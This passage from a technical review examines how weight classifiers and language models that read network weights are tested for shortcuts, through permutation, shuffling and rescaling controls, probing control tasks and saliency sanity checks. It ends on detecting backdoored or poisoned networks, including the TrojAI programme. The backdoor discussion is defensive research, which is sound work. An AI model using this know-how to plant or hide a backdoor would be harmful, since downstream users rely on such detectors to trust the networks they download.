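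For example, if a layer has rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), its output doesn't depend on the second input and WᵀW has 10 and 0 on the diagonal, whichever row comes first. Moving the same four values around freely could produce the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The output would then depend on the second input, and the diagonal of WᵀW would be 9 and 1.

This kind of information could be useful to a classifier like Atkinson's, whose base models all share the same pretrained early layers. Atkinson chose this design partly in the hope that the retrained weights would have similar distributions whatever category a network had learned, which would make statistical shortcuts less useful. But sharing the early layers also means that each input to the first retrained layer represents the same feature in every base model. If one of these inputs responds to fur, networks trained to recognise dogs may have large weights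 on it. A function-breaking permutation keeps those large weights, so a weight classifier could still output "dog" for a network that can no longer recognise dogs, without using either the network's behaviour or a weight-distribution statistic.

If each unit's bias moves with its row, the permutation changes only the pairing between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. In the worked example, the incoming rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The two possible pairings give f and −f. If the biases stay in place, the permutation also changes the input at which each unit becomes active.

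Reordering the outgoing weights instead of the rows also breaks the pairing between each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. With a suitable order, this edit produces the same new function as reordering the rows, so the two edited networks differ only by a function-preserving permutation of the hidden units. A classifier that treats the two networks differently must be using the positions of the weights.

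### A ladder of controls

Each edit in this table is stronger than the one above it and preserves less of the structure that a row permutation leaves intact.

| Edit to a weight matrix | What it preserves | What it removes for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the rows | All values, the set of row norms, singular values, WᵀW | Pairing of incoming and outgoing weights |
| Permute the rows and shuffle the values within each row | All values, the set of row norms | Which inputs the layer reads |
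| Shuffle all values in the matrix | All values | Row norms |
| Draw new values from a matched distribution | Chosen statistics, approximately | The exact values, including extreme ones |

If predictions survive the row permutation but not the shuffling within rows, the classifier probably depends on which inputs the layer reads or on the singular values. If they survive the full shuffle, the distribution of values is enough to produce them. If they also survive replacing each value with a draw from a normal distribution with the original mean and variance, no finer detail of the distribution is necessary.

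In a layer with 2,304 weights, such as the second convolutional layer in Unterthiner and colleagues' collection, the standard deviation of a new normal sample would typically differ from its target by about 1.5 percent by chance. That difference could affect a classifier that is very sensitive to scale. The experimenter can remove it by shifting and rescaling the sample to match the original mean and variance exactly.

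A random rotation, by contrast, changes the individual values of W but preserves WᵀW and the singular values. It replaces W with RW, where R is a rotation matrix. Rotating the worked example's matrix by 45 degrees turns its ones and zeros into values of about 0.71 and −0.71. If a classifier stays accurate after rotation but not after shuffling, it is more likely to be using WᵀW than the distribution of values.

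Unterthiner and colleagues tried several edits of this kind on a predictor that reads all 4,970 weights and biases. They shuffled values within individual layers and across the whole network, either keeping weights and biases separate or mixing them. Mixing them within a layer preserves the layer's values as a whole but changes the statistics of the biases, and in their collection the range of the biases often correlated with accuracy. A control for the 56 statistics should therefore shuffle each block of weights and each block of biases separately.

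### Measuring the change in function

An edit that should change a network's function may change it very little. Atkinson writes that the permuted base models should behave randomly, but does not report measuring their behaviour. Unterthiner and colleagues recorded how much each edit changed the predicted accuracy, but not the edited networks' actual accuracy. If the edited network's behaviour isn't measured, an unchanged prediction could mean either that the classifier ignores the function or that the function hardly changed.

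A random perturbation can easily leave a small network's function unchanged. With two hidden units, a random permutation leaves the rows where they are half the time. Shuffling the four values in the worked example's matrix can give six distinct arrangements. One gives f, so a random shuffle leaves the function unchanged one time in six. Of the others, one gives −f, two give relu(x₁ + x₂) or its negative, and two give a network whose output is always 0. An unchanged function is much less likely in larger layers, but a random permutation still leaves one unit in place on average, whatever the layer's size. Moving every unit along by one position ensures that none stays in place.

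Large networks can keep part of their original function after an edit for other reasons. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, randomised single layers of ResNet-34, an image network, and found that its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which add a block's input h to the block's own result g(h), so much of the signal bypasses a randomised layer. Binder and colleagues also point out that if the early layers don't respond to some feature of an image, no change to the later layers can make the network respond to it.

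The remedy is to run the original and edited networks on the same inputs and report how often their outputs agree. The result depends on which inputs are used. In the worked example, f and −f both output 0 whenever x₁ and x₂ are negative, so a test on only negative inputs would show no difference between them. For a network with a backdoor, the comparison should include triggered inputs, since an edit could disable the backdoor while hardly changing the network's outputs on ordinary inputs.

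The measurement can also show what the classifier should predict. If the label is accuracy, a classifier that represents behaviour should predict the edited network's new accuracy. If the label is the category that the network learned to recognise, the edited network may no longer recognise any category. No answer is then correct, and the experimenter can test only whether the classifier still predicts the original category.

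Edits that should preserve the function need checking too. Multiplying all the parameters of a ReLU network by the same positive number c leaves its accuracy unchanged if the network has no biases. Unterthiner and colleagues state this without the condition, but their networks have biases. Suppose a network with one hidden unit gives class A the score relu(x) and class B a constant score of 1.5, which comes from a bias. For x = 1, the network chooses B. Doubling every parameter doubles both weights on the path to A, so A's score rises from 1 to 4, while B's rises only from 1.5 to 3, and the network chooses A. To preserve the choice in a ReLU network with biases, the experimenter has to multiply the weights by c and the biases in layer l by c^l. This rescaling can still change the choice in networks with tanh activations, which make up about half of the collection.

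### Networks unlike those in training

A shuffled network, like other heavily edited inputs, may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes a changed prediction hard to interpret. The classifier may have responded to the change in function or only to the unfamiliar weights. Tests of explanations for image networks have the same problem. Binder and colleagues observe that randomising a network's weights makes the network implausible, just as covering part of an image makes the image implausible.

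An unchanged prediction is easier to interpret than a changed one. If the function has measurably changed and the classifier gives the same answer, its answer for that network doesn't depend on the part of the function that changed. But the classifier might use behaviour for ordinary networks and fall back on statistics when the perturbed weights no longer implement a coherent function. The test therefore shows that the surviving cues are enough to produce the prediction, but not that the classifier usually relies on them.

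Function-preserving permutations mostly avoid the objection, since training from random weights is equally likely to produce any order of the hidden units. Rescaling is more open to it, because training rarely makes a unit's incoming weights ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller. A more cautious experimenter would choose factors that keep each layer's norm within the range found in the collection. For example, if a layer's norm is typically 10 in clean networks and 12 in poisoned ones, multiplying the layer's incoming weights and biases by 1.2 in a clean network and dividing its outgoing weights by 1.2 gives it a typical poisoned norm. If the classifier then labels the network as poisoned, the norm is a likely explanation, although the combination of norms in the two layers may still be unusual.

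Some edits that change a network's function also produce plausible networks. A network that computes −f is as natural as one that computes f, since training on negated targets could produce it. Swapping two output units of an image classifier, together with their weights and biases, gives a network much like one trained with those two labels exchanged. If a classifier predicts accuracy from weights, its prediction should change after the swap. Unfamiliar weights would be a poor explanation if it didn't.

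Another approach is to train a new weight classifier on shuffled networks with their original labels. Shuffled networks are then in the training distribution, and the new classifier's accuracy shows how much information about the label survives the shuffle. But this is a partial-input baseline, so it doesn't show which information the original classifier uses.

### When a prediction changes only partly

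Most classifiers probably use both the weight statistics and the function. Suppose a classifier's logit is 2s + g, where s is a cue from the weight statistics and g is a cue from the function. Both cues equal 1 for poisoned networks and −1 for clean ones. An edit that reverses g and leaves s alone reduces the size of the logit from 3 to 1 but doesn't change its sign. The classifier's accuracy against the original labels stays at 100 percent, so it appears to ignore the function. But the probability it assigns to the predicted class falls from 95 to 73 percent, because the logit still depends on g.

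If the logit is s + 2g, the same edit reverses every prediction, so the classifier appears to ignore the statistics. If the edit instead makes g random, accuracy falls to 50 percent, as it would for a classifier that used g alone. The change in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much each cue contributes, and an experimenter should also report the change in the logit.

A partial fall in accuracy has other possible causes. The classifier may use statistics for some networks and behaviour for others, in which case some logits would change a lot and the rest would not change. Or it may use a single cue that is neither, such as the singular values, which a row permutation preserves and a full shuffle disturbs. Comparing several edits from the ladder can distinguish these cases better than repeating one edit.

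### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study language models had a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word from a model's internal activity. A probe may score well because the model has represented the property, or because the probe has learned to infer it from something simpler. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

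They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags but 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the first probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

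A perturbation changes the input, whereas a control task changes only the labels. Random labels show how much a learner could memorise, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut can easily pass this test. In the invented collection, training length alone gives an AUC of 0.90, while a classifier trained on random labels would have an AUC of about 0.5 on new networks. The classifier that uses training length beats the control by about 0.40, a high selectivity, although it has learned nothing about backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

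A better control keeps the suspected shortcut in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning recovers the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The equivalent control for the invented collection shuffles labels among networks with the same training length. This control also reaches an AUC of 0.90, so the classifier no longer beats it.

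Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also reject the distinction between a model that represents a property and a probe that has learned the task. A language model's activations normally preserve all the information in the sentence, so a good enough probe can always recover the property. Similarly, a perfect weight classifier could always work out a network's behaviour from its weights, so it is more useful to ask what a particular classifier does with the weights.

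As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which remove information from the input and leave the labels alone. They measure the gain

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where T is the label, R is the full input, c(R) is the reduced input, and H is the uncertainty about the label that remains. Processing an input can't add information, so the true gain is never negative. Estimates can be negative, however, because real probes are imperfect. In six of eleven languages, a probe on the language model BERT predicted parts of speech no better than a probe on word vectors that ignore context. The 56 weight statistics are also a control function, and their better score than the full weights on grayscale CIFAR-10 is the same effect. A shuffled weight matrix is a control function too, one that removes the positions of the values.

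Other work questions whether control tasks measure what Hewitt and Liang intended. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that a model's activity makes words easy to identify, so the control score doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

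### Randomisation checks for saliency maps

A test more similar to the weight permutation comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, and also one at a time. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. They reasoned that a method is unsuitable for a task if its output stays the same under a change that ought to matter for that task.

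Gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel affects the class score, changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses only the image.

Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from standard random distributions and don't describe matching them to the trained values. This is enough to detect a saliency method that ignores the weights altogether. It would be a poor test of a weight classifier because it changes the weights' statistics along with the network's function, so either could explain a change in the classifier's output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions a version that shuffles a layer's trained weights, which is closer to a suitable test for a weight classifier.

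The result can depend on how researchers compare the outputs. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from integrated gradients, another saliency method, stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the values. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Ignoring signs can also hide a difference in the worked network. At (2, 1), the gradient is (1, −1) for f and (−1, 1) for −f, so the absolute values are the same even though the functions are opposite.

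Binder and colleagues criticise the use of randomisation checks to rank saliency methods. They prove that a map of random noise scores extremely well, because noise from the original network is unrelated to noise from the randomised one. They also found that Guided Backprop, which does badly in the randomisation check, is better than several gradient methods at identifying the image regions that affect a network's output when blurred. For a weight classifier, the function-preserving edit guards against rewarding noise, because a noisy classifier's output will change under that edit too.

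Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can also mislead. In MNIST, a digit is the only object in each picture, so a map that highlights the digit may be right for both a trained network and a random one. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. Guided Backprop's maps for this network clearly differed from those for a random network. In another task, each input combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label, and after training the maps highlighted only the relevant photograph. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but conclude that the check may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

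Shuffling weights is also a limited test of classifiers that predict accuracy. Many networks in the collection of Unterthiner and colleagues perform at chance level, and shuffling their weights will usually leave them there. An unchanged prediction for such a network is correct, so it isn't evidence that the classifier ignores behaviour. The test is informative only for networks that were accurate before shuffling and inaccurate after it.

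## Perturbation experiments on weight classifiers

In a December 2024 project advised by the interpretability researcher David Bau, Atkinson ran the most direct published test of whether a weight classifier relies on a network's function or its weight statistics. The interpretation of the result depends on how Atkinson built the networks and the classifier.

### Reading a category from retrained layers

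The base models are 60,000 copies of SqueezeNet 1.1, an image classifier with 1.2 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. In each copy, Atkinson replaced about 400,000 weights in the later layers with random values and trained the network to tell one randomly chosen ImageNet category from the other 999. Each category has about 60 copies.

The weight classifier is a transformer with six layers and 400 million weights, over 300 times as many as a base model. Its input is seven tokens, one for each retrained weight matrix, which is flattened and mapped to 1,024 numbers. It outputs a score for every category. At first it overfitted quickly. On unfamiliar base models, its ten highest scores included the right category 47 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

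Atkinson then added up to 400 copies of each base model to the training set, with the hidden units reordered in ways that preserve the model's function. This raised the top-ten accuracy to 86.2 percent, and the classifier's first choice was right 71.3 percent of the time. Atkinson aimed to encourage a representation of behaviour that doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units. But weight-distribution statistics don't depend on that order either, so training on the extra copies doesn't steer the classifier towards behaviour over statistics.

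Atkinson hoped that retraining only part of a pretrained network would make weight statistics less useful to the classifier, since the new layers must all build on the same meaningful features. A classifier trained on the mean and variance of each of the seven matrices would test this, but Atkinson reports no such baseline. The large number of categories also helps. Atkinson expects shortcuts to be a greater danger when there are few possible answers, and identifying one of 1,000 categories takes about ten bits of information, compared with one bit for separating clean from poisoned networks.

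### Networks trained on two categories

To test whether the classifier still worked when the base models changed slightly, Atkinson trained a few networks to recognise two categories instead of one. A classifier that represents these networks well should give its two highest scores to those two categories.

| Result | Top 2 scores | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one category found | 28.8% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 99.9% |
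| At least one, by guessing | 0.4% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 75.0% |
| Both categories found | 1.4% | 8.1% | 45.7% | 87.1% |
| Both, by guessing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

The average success rate for a single category is half the sum of the classifier's two success rates in a column. With ten scores, it is about 32 percent, far below the 86.2 percent for networks trained on one category. If the classifier found each category independently, it would find both in about 10 percent of networks, close to the observed 8.1 percent. The agreement is similar with 100 scores (48 percent expected, 45.7 percent observed).

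Some of the drop is expected, because every training example had exactly one right answer, so training pushed all the other scores down. The remaining performance is well above chance, but the classifier may not be relying on the network's behaviour. A network trained on dogs and buses might have large weights on both a fur feature and a wheel feature, and a classifier could recognise either category from those weights alone.

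### Permuting one layer after another

The more demanding test uses function-breaking permutations. Atkinson reordered the hidden units in one or more layers of the base models without making the matching change to the weights on the other side of those units, then tested whether the trained classifier could still predict the original category. Permuting one layer lowered accuracy, though it stayed well above chance, and each additional layer lowered it further. Atkinson concludes that the classifier isn't perfectly sensitive to behaviour but uses more than the weight statistics of each layer.

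The claim about statistics is the more secure of the two. Reordering a layer doesn't change its weight-distribution statistics, so a classifier that used only these statistics would give the same answers. An unfamiliar order of units probably didn't cause the drop either. The retrained layers started from random weights, so the units of the unpermuted test networks were already in arbitrary order, and the classifier handled those networks well. It must use some information about how the layers fit together.

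The claim about behaviour depends on the permuted networks behaving differently, which Atkinson assumed but did not measure. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, measured the effect of a milder edit on 60 small networks trained on CIFAR-10. They swapped two columns of the last weight matrix, so that two hidden units exchanged their outgoing weights. The swap changed a typical network's answers on about 1,500 of 10,000 test images, but it changed no answers for eight of the networks. Reordering a whole layer should disrupt a network more than one swap, so the assumption is plausible for most of Atkinson's networks, but it needs checking.

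A comparison of a permuted network's outputs with the original's should report agreement on photographs of the trained category separately. Each of Atkinson's base models detects a category that makes up about one in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A permuted network that always outputs "no" would therefore agree with an accurate original on about 99.9 percent of a representative sample, even though it had lost the ability to recognise its category.

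Even if the function did change, the remaining accuracy might not come from weight statistics, because permuting the first retrained layer preserves its links to particular frozen features. Shuffling the values within each row of that layer's matrices would destroy those links but keep the distribution of values. If accuracy then fell to chance, the links would explain the remaining accuracy better than weight statistics would.

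The size of the effect is also uncertain. Atkinson presents the results in a graph and does not state the accuracies in the text. With 1,000 categories, an accuracy of 5 percent would already be 50 times chance, so "much better than chance" could reflect very different degrees of reliance on surviving cues. No replication of this test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

### Recurrent networks that recognise strings

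Atkinson also trained a smaller weight classifier, with 3 million weights, on recurrent networks with about 5,000 weights each. These base models all had to reject strings containing the letter b, which made up a third of their training strings and were easy to classify. The other strings contained only a's. Some base models had to accept all of these, and others only those of even length. The weight classifier had to tell which of the two rules a base model had learned. Trained without any permuted copies, it had a mean squared error of 0.72 after 60,000 base models, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000.

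The strings had at most ten letters, so the two rules disagree only on the five strings made of one, three, five, seven or nine a's. But the rules also lead to different proportions of correct strings in the training data. If the strings made only of a's were spread equally over the lengths from zero to ten, about 61 percent of all strings were correct under the permissive rule and 30 percent under the stricter one. A network trained on twice as many correct strings may end up with a higher output bias, and the classifier could identify the rule from that bias alone. Atkinson reports no permutation test on these networks, so the very low error is weak evidence of what the classifier had learned.

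### Shuffling the input of an accuracy predictor

Four years earlier, Unterthiner and colleagues had used similar edits to test a predictor of network accuracy. The predictor used gradient boosting on all 4,970 weights and biases of networks trained on grayscale CIFAR-10, and its R² on unaltered networks was 0.97. They altered 1,000 test networks and averaged the absolute change in predicted accuracy.

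| Values shuffled within | Mean change, weights and biases kept separate | Mean change, weights and biases mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three convolutional layers | 1.3 points | 3.1 points |
| The last layer | 5.9 points | 6.8 points |
| Each of the four layers | 6.7 points | 8.9 points |

Shuffling all values across the whole network changed the prediction by 11.0 points on average.

The true accuracies in this collection have a standard deviation of about 11.7 points, and the predictor's typical error on unaltered networks is about 2.0 points. Shuffling the convolutional layers changed the prediction by less than this typical error. Shuffling the last layer changed it by half a standard deviation, and shuffling everything changed it by almost a full standard deviation. For comparison, if the accuracies followed a normal distribution, which they don't quite, replacing every prediction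 with the collection's mean accuracy would change the predictions by about 9 points on average. Shuffling everything therefore seems to destroy most of the information that the predictor uses.

A predictor that followed the function would have reacted much more strongly to the convolutional shuffle. Suppose that shuffling these layers reduces every network to about 10 percent accuracy, as seems likely. The correct prediction then falls, on average, by m, the distance between the collection's average accuracy and 10 percent. The accuracies range from about 10 to 56 percent, and for any distribution confined to that range

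m(46 − m) ≥ σ²

where σ is the standard deviation. With σ = 11.7, m must be at least 3.2 points. It would be that low only if every network scored either 10 or 56 percent, so the real figure is surely higher. The predictor's average change was 1.3 points, and it therefore cannot have been tracking the damage. This argument depends on the accuracy of the shuffled networks, which Unterthiner and colleagues did not report.

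The predictor may have made little use of the convolutional layers. Shuffling their weights would then hardly affect it, whether or not their statistics contain useful information, so the experiment doesn't show that the predictor relied on those statistics. A predictor given only the last layer does almost as well as one given all the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues also counted how often the decision trees used each number, and found that they made heavy use of the last layer, especially its biases.

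Reliance on the biases would also explain why mixing made a larger difference. The last layer has 160 weights and ten biases. After a random mix, on average fewer than one of the ten bias positions still holds a bias, so mixing removes the range of the biases, which often correlates with accuracy in this collection.

### Multiplying all the weights

Unterthiner and colleagues also multiplied every weight and bias by the same number. Factors of 2, 10 and 100 changed the predicted accuracy by 4.0, 4.7 and 4.7 points on average, while factors of 0.1 and 0.001 changed it by 11.4 and 13.5 points. They describe the predictor as invariant to factors above 1 but sensitive to factors below 1. They consider invariance correct because, they say, multiplying a ReLU network's parameters doesn't change its accuracy.

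As the earlier example with two classes showed, that is true only without biases. By layer l, the part of the signal that comes from the image has grown by c^l, while the layer's biases b_l have grown only by c. The rescaled network therefore chooses the same class as a network with the original weights and the biases

b_l / c^(l−1)

The networks in this collection have four layers, so a factor of 10 is equivalent to dividing the last layer's biases by 1,000, which almost removes them. A factor of 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying them by 1,000. These biases then outweigh everything that depends on the image, and the network gives the same answer for every image unless the biases were almost equal to begin with. Networks with tanh activations also tend towards a constant answer when the factor is very small, since tanh(z) is close to z for small z.

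A previously accurate network should therefore fall to about 10 percent accuracy when its parameters shrink enough, so the prediction should also change a lot. A predictor that tracked the network's function would show some of the sensitivity that Unterthiner and colleagues present as a missing invariance. For large scaling factors, the correct prediction depends on how much each network relies on its biases, and finding it requires running the rescaled networks.

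But the pattern may have nothing to do with the function. A decision tree tests only whether a number is above or below a threshold. Once scaling by 10 has pushed most weights past every threshold, scaling by 100 makes little further difference, which fits the almost identical changes of 4.65 and 4.70 points. Shrinking the weights moves them all towards zero, where the trees can hardly distinguish between networks. A change of 4 points or more is also too large to count as invariance, since it is at least twice the predictor's typical error.

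### Keeping the function and changing the statistics

*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several trained weight classifiers with weight edits that don't change the function a network computes. The base models are neural fields, small networks that each store one image by computing a value for every pair of coordinates. The classifier has to recognise what the image shows from the network's weights. The simplest experiment used six kinds of shape, 32 hidden ReLU units per network, and 120 test networks.

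The edit reorders the units and multiplies each unit's incoming weights and bias by a factor between 1/16 and 16, then divides its outgoing weight by the same factor. It leaves the output unit's bias unchanged. Unlike the rescaling that Unterthiner and colleagues used, the edit preserves the function of a network with biases.

A linear classifier that received only weight statistics recognised 96.7 percent of the original shapes. After the edit it recognised 24.2 percent, while guessing would give about 17 percent. Of the 120 predictions, 87 changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Reordering doesn't affect these statistics, so the rescaling must have caused the whole drop. A classifier that received every unit's weights but ignored the order of the units fell from 96.7 to 20.0 percent. A classifier that ran the networks at 81 points and used only their outputs was right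 every time, both before and after the edit, so the images were still recognisable.

This is unusually clear evidence of a shortcut. Weight statistics predicted the shape almost perfectly on ordinary test networks, and the predictions collapsed when rescaling changed the statistics but not the function. The rescaled networks are unlike those in training, but that objection is weaker here than for an edit that breaks the function, because a classifier whose output depended only on the function would have given the same answers however unusual the weights were.

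A perturbation can also change a classifier's predictions without much effect on its accuracy. In another experiment, Cha and colleagues used networks with sine activations, where adding a full period to a hidden unit's bias does not change its output. On 10,000 networks that stored CIFAR-10 images, a shift of one period changed 7.3 percent of one classifier's predictions but hardly changed its accuracy, because newly correct predictions largely offset newly wrong ones. A shift of three periods changed 22.0 percent of the predictions but reduced accuracy only from 57.8 to 54.4 percent. The share of changed predictions is therefore a better measure of reliance on the weights' exact values than the change in accuracy.

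### A simulator that ignored the weights

Kabra and colleagues found their shortcut in a different way, in October 2026, while testing whether a language model could learn to compute another network's output from its weights. They used Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights as the language model. The base models were single-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors. Every training step used a new base model, so the language model could not memorise any of them.

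Kabra and colleagues first trained a language model to multiply a random ten-row matrix W by a random vector h and name the largest of the ten results. Accuracy stayed near 10 percent for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92 percent around step 2,200. When they removed the tags that mark which tokens are weights, the model never learned the task.

There is no shortcut in this exercise. The rows of W are independent and have the same distribution, so h alone gives no clue about which row will produce the largest result. The next task was to predict the output of a feed-forward block, which computes

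h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h)

where GELU is an activation function similar to ReLU. Here h appears in the answer directly, and the language model stalled at the 45 percent accuracy that h alone can achieve. Kabra and colleagues also examined the gradients and found that the two weight matrices received comparatively little of the training signal.

The match between 45 percent and the 45.1 percent of the baseline without weights is strong but indirect evidence that the language model ignores the weights. A perturbation experiment would settle the question by keeping h, replacing W₁ and W₂ with the matrices of another base model, and counting how often the prediction changes. If the language model ignores the weights, the prediction should never change.

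Kabra and colleagues solved the problem by splitting the computation between the language model and ordinary code. The language model only multiplies by weight matrices, in five separate passes for each run of the base model. The code does everything else, including adding h. After training that began with random matrices and ended with real transformers, the system correctly predicted 99.0 percent of the outputs of unfamiliar base models.

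The paper attributes the earlier failure to the difficulty of chaining several operations in one pass. That may be right, but the new procedure both shortened the computation and removed the shortcut, by taking h out of the language model's target. Training the language model to predict only W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h) in a single pass would show which change mattered. If it succeeded, that would mean the shortcut had been preventing it from learning to read the weights.

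### Rewiring tests on language models

By November 2026, several groups were testing general-purpose language models by giving them a small network's weights as text. Some used function-preserving permutations as a control. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which tested Claude, verified on 4,096 random inputs that the permutation did not change the network's output, but found the control close to trivial.

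Kumar and Najan used a function-breaking permutation, the swap of outgoing weights described earlier. They argue that it can expose a shortcut only if the cues that survive the swap predict the label on the original networks, since otherwise there is no shortcut to rely on. In their experiment, a commercial model, requested as GPT-6.1 Sol, answered every question about 24 tiny networks correctly, both before and after the swap. But predictors that used only surviving statistics were near chance on these networks, so the perfect score didn't show that the model would resist a shortcut if one were available. Atkinson's collection is a promising place to run the test, because the accuracy that remained after a permutation suggests that predictive cues survived.

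The choice of label also affects what a perturbation experiment can show. In the 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the change in accuracy after the chosen swap had a correlation of 0.975 with the change after a random swap in the same network. A weight classifier could therefore predict the new accuracy quite well if it only detected that the network was damaged and had learned how much accuracy such networks usually lose. Repeating the shuffles of Unterthiner and colleagues and measuring the true accuracies would leave the same ambiguity. The network's answers to individual inputs are more informative labels, since a random swap typically reproduced only 14 percent of the answers changed by the chosen swap.

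Kumar and Najan found no ordinary collection of networks that met all their conditions, so they built an artificial one. Each hidden unit in these networks supports one of three classes, and its incoming weights show which one. A simple rule can therefore guess a network's answer without information about how the incoming and outgoing weights are paired. On 24 such networks, the rule was right 94.8 percent of the time before the swap. On the inputs where the swap changed the network's answer, the rule's guess could not change, and it matched the new answer 5.7 percent of the time.

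The open language model Qwen3.8-27B could have used the same shortcut but didn't appear to. On inputs whose answer had changed, it gave the new answer 90.6 percent of the time and the old one 1.0 percent of the time. In a replication that Kumar and Najan registered before generating its 24 new networks, the figures were 87.5 and 0 percent. A DeepSeek model gave the new answer 77.1 percent of the time and the old one 4.2 percent.

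These models could reason step by step before answering. Qwen used about 25,000 tokens per question, and with this reasoning switched off, it did no better with the weights than without them. A trained weight classifier such as Atkinson's can't work through a network's computation in this way, so the good result may not apply to it. The networks were also tiny, with four inputs and eight hidden units.

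Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, obtained a less favourable result with larger networks of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 had to identify the training data from the weights without running any code. It correctly named CIFAR-10 for one network, with a stated confidence of 90 percent. Shuffling the values within each of that network's 22 arrays reduced the network's accuracy from 82.36 to 7.78 percent, but Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45 percent confidence.

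Claude may have been relying on the shape of the network, which no shuffle changes. Inputs of 32 × 32 pixels and ten outputs are typical of CIFAR-10, and Claude also named CIFAR-10 for three networks of this shape that were trained to recognise fast food. Shape wasn't the only cue, because Claude said that another network of this shape, trained on Japanese characters, was for handwritten digits.

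Ahmed also moved the outputs for vehicles to new positions without changing what the network had learned. Claude found the group of vehicle outputs in its new place, so it had read some structure from the last layer. But it named the classes according to CIFAR-10's standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Ahmed ran each of these conditions only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader, so the experiment doesn't establish the limit of what Claude can do.

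### Shuffling in transfer learning and pruning

At about the time of the first tests on weight classifiers, Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the same reasoning in *Transfusion*, a study of medical image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced the pretrained weights with random values that had the same mean and variance in each layer. This removed everything the networks had learned about images, yet they still trained faster than networks that started from ordinary random weights. Part of the benefit of pretraining therefore came from the scale of the weights.

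In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) examined methods that decide before training which weights to remove. They kept the number of weights removed from each layer but shuffled which ones were removed. The trained networks were at least as accurate as without the shuffle, so the methods' choices of individual weights had contributed nothing beyond the proportion to remove from each layer. Accuracy fell when they applied the same shuffle to a method that removes weights after training, which showed that the shuffle could detect a dependence on position where one existed. Kumar and Najan included a similar check by running their swap on a program that computes the network's output exactly. Neither Atkinson nor Unterthiner and colleagues reports a reference classifier known to follow the function.

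## Backdoor detectors on models unlike their training set

People who check a downloaded network for a backdoor seldom know how it was trained or which attack to look for, so a detector is of little use to them unless it works on networks unlike those it was trained on. Researchers have tested detectors on such networks many times since 2020, because competitions kept supplying new networks and new kinds of attack kept appearing.

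### The TrojAI rounds

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. As Reese and colleagues explain, the programme focused on inspecting networks after training, because many organisations use networks from outside suppliers and never see the training data. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of network and to removing backdoors.

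The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task, such as image classification or question answering. Teams received networks labelled clean or poisoned and used them to build a detector. A server at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the detector on hidden networks and posted its score on a public leaderboard.

Hidden test networks prevent a team from fitting its detector to the test labels, but they share any confound that the organisers built into the training networks.

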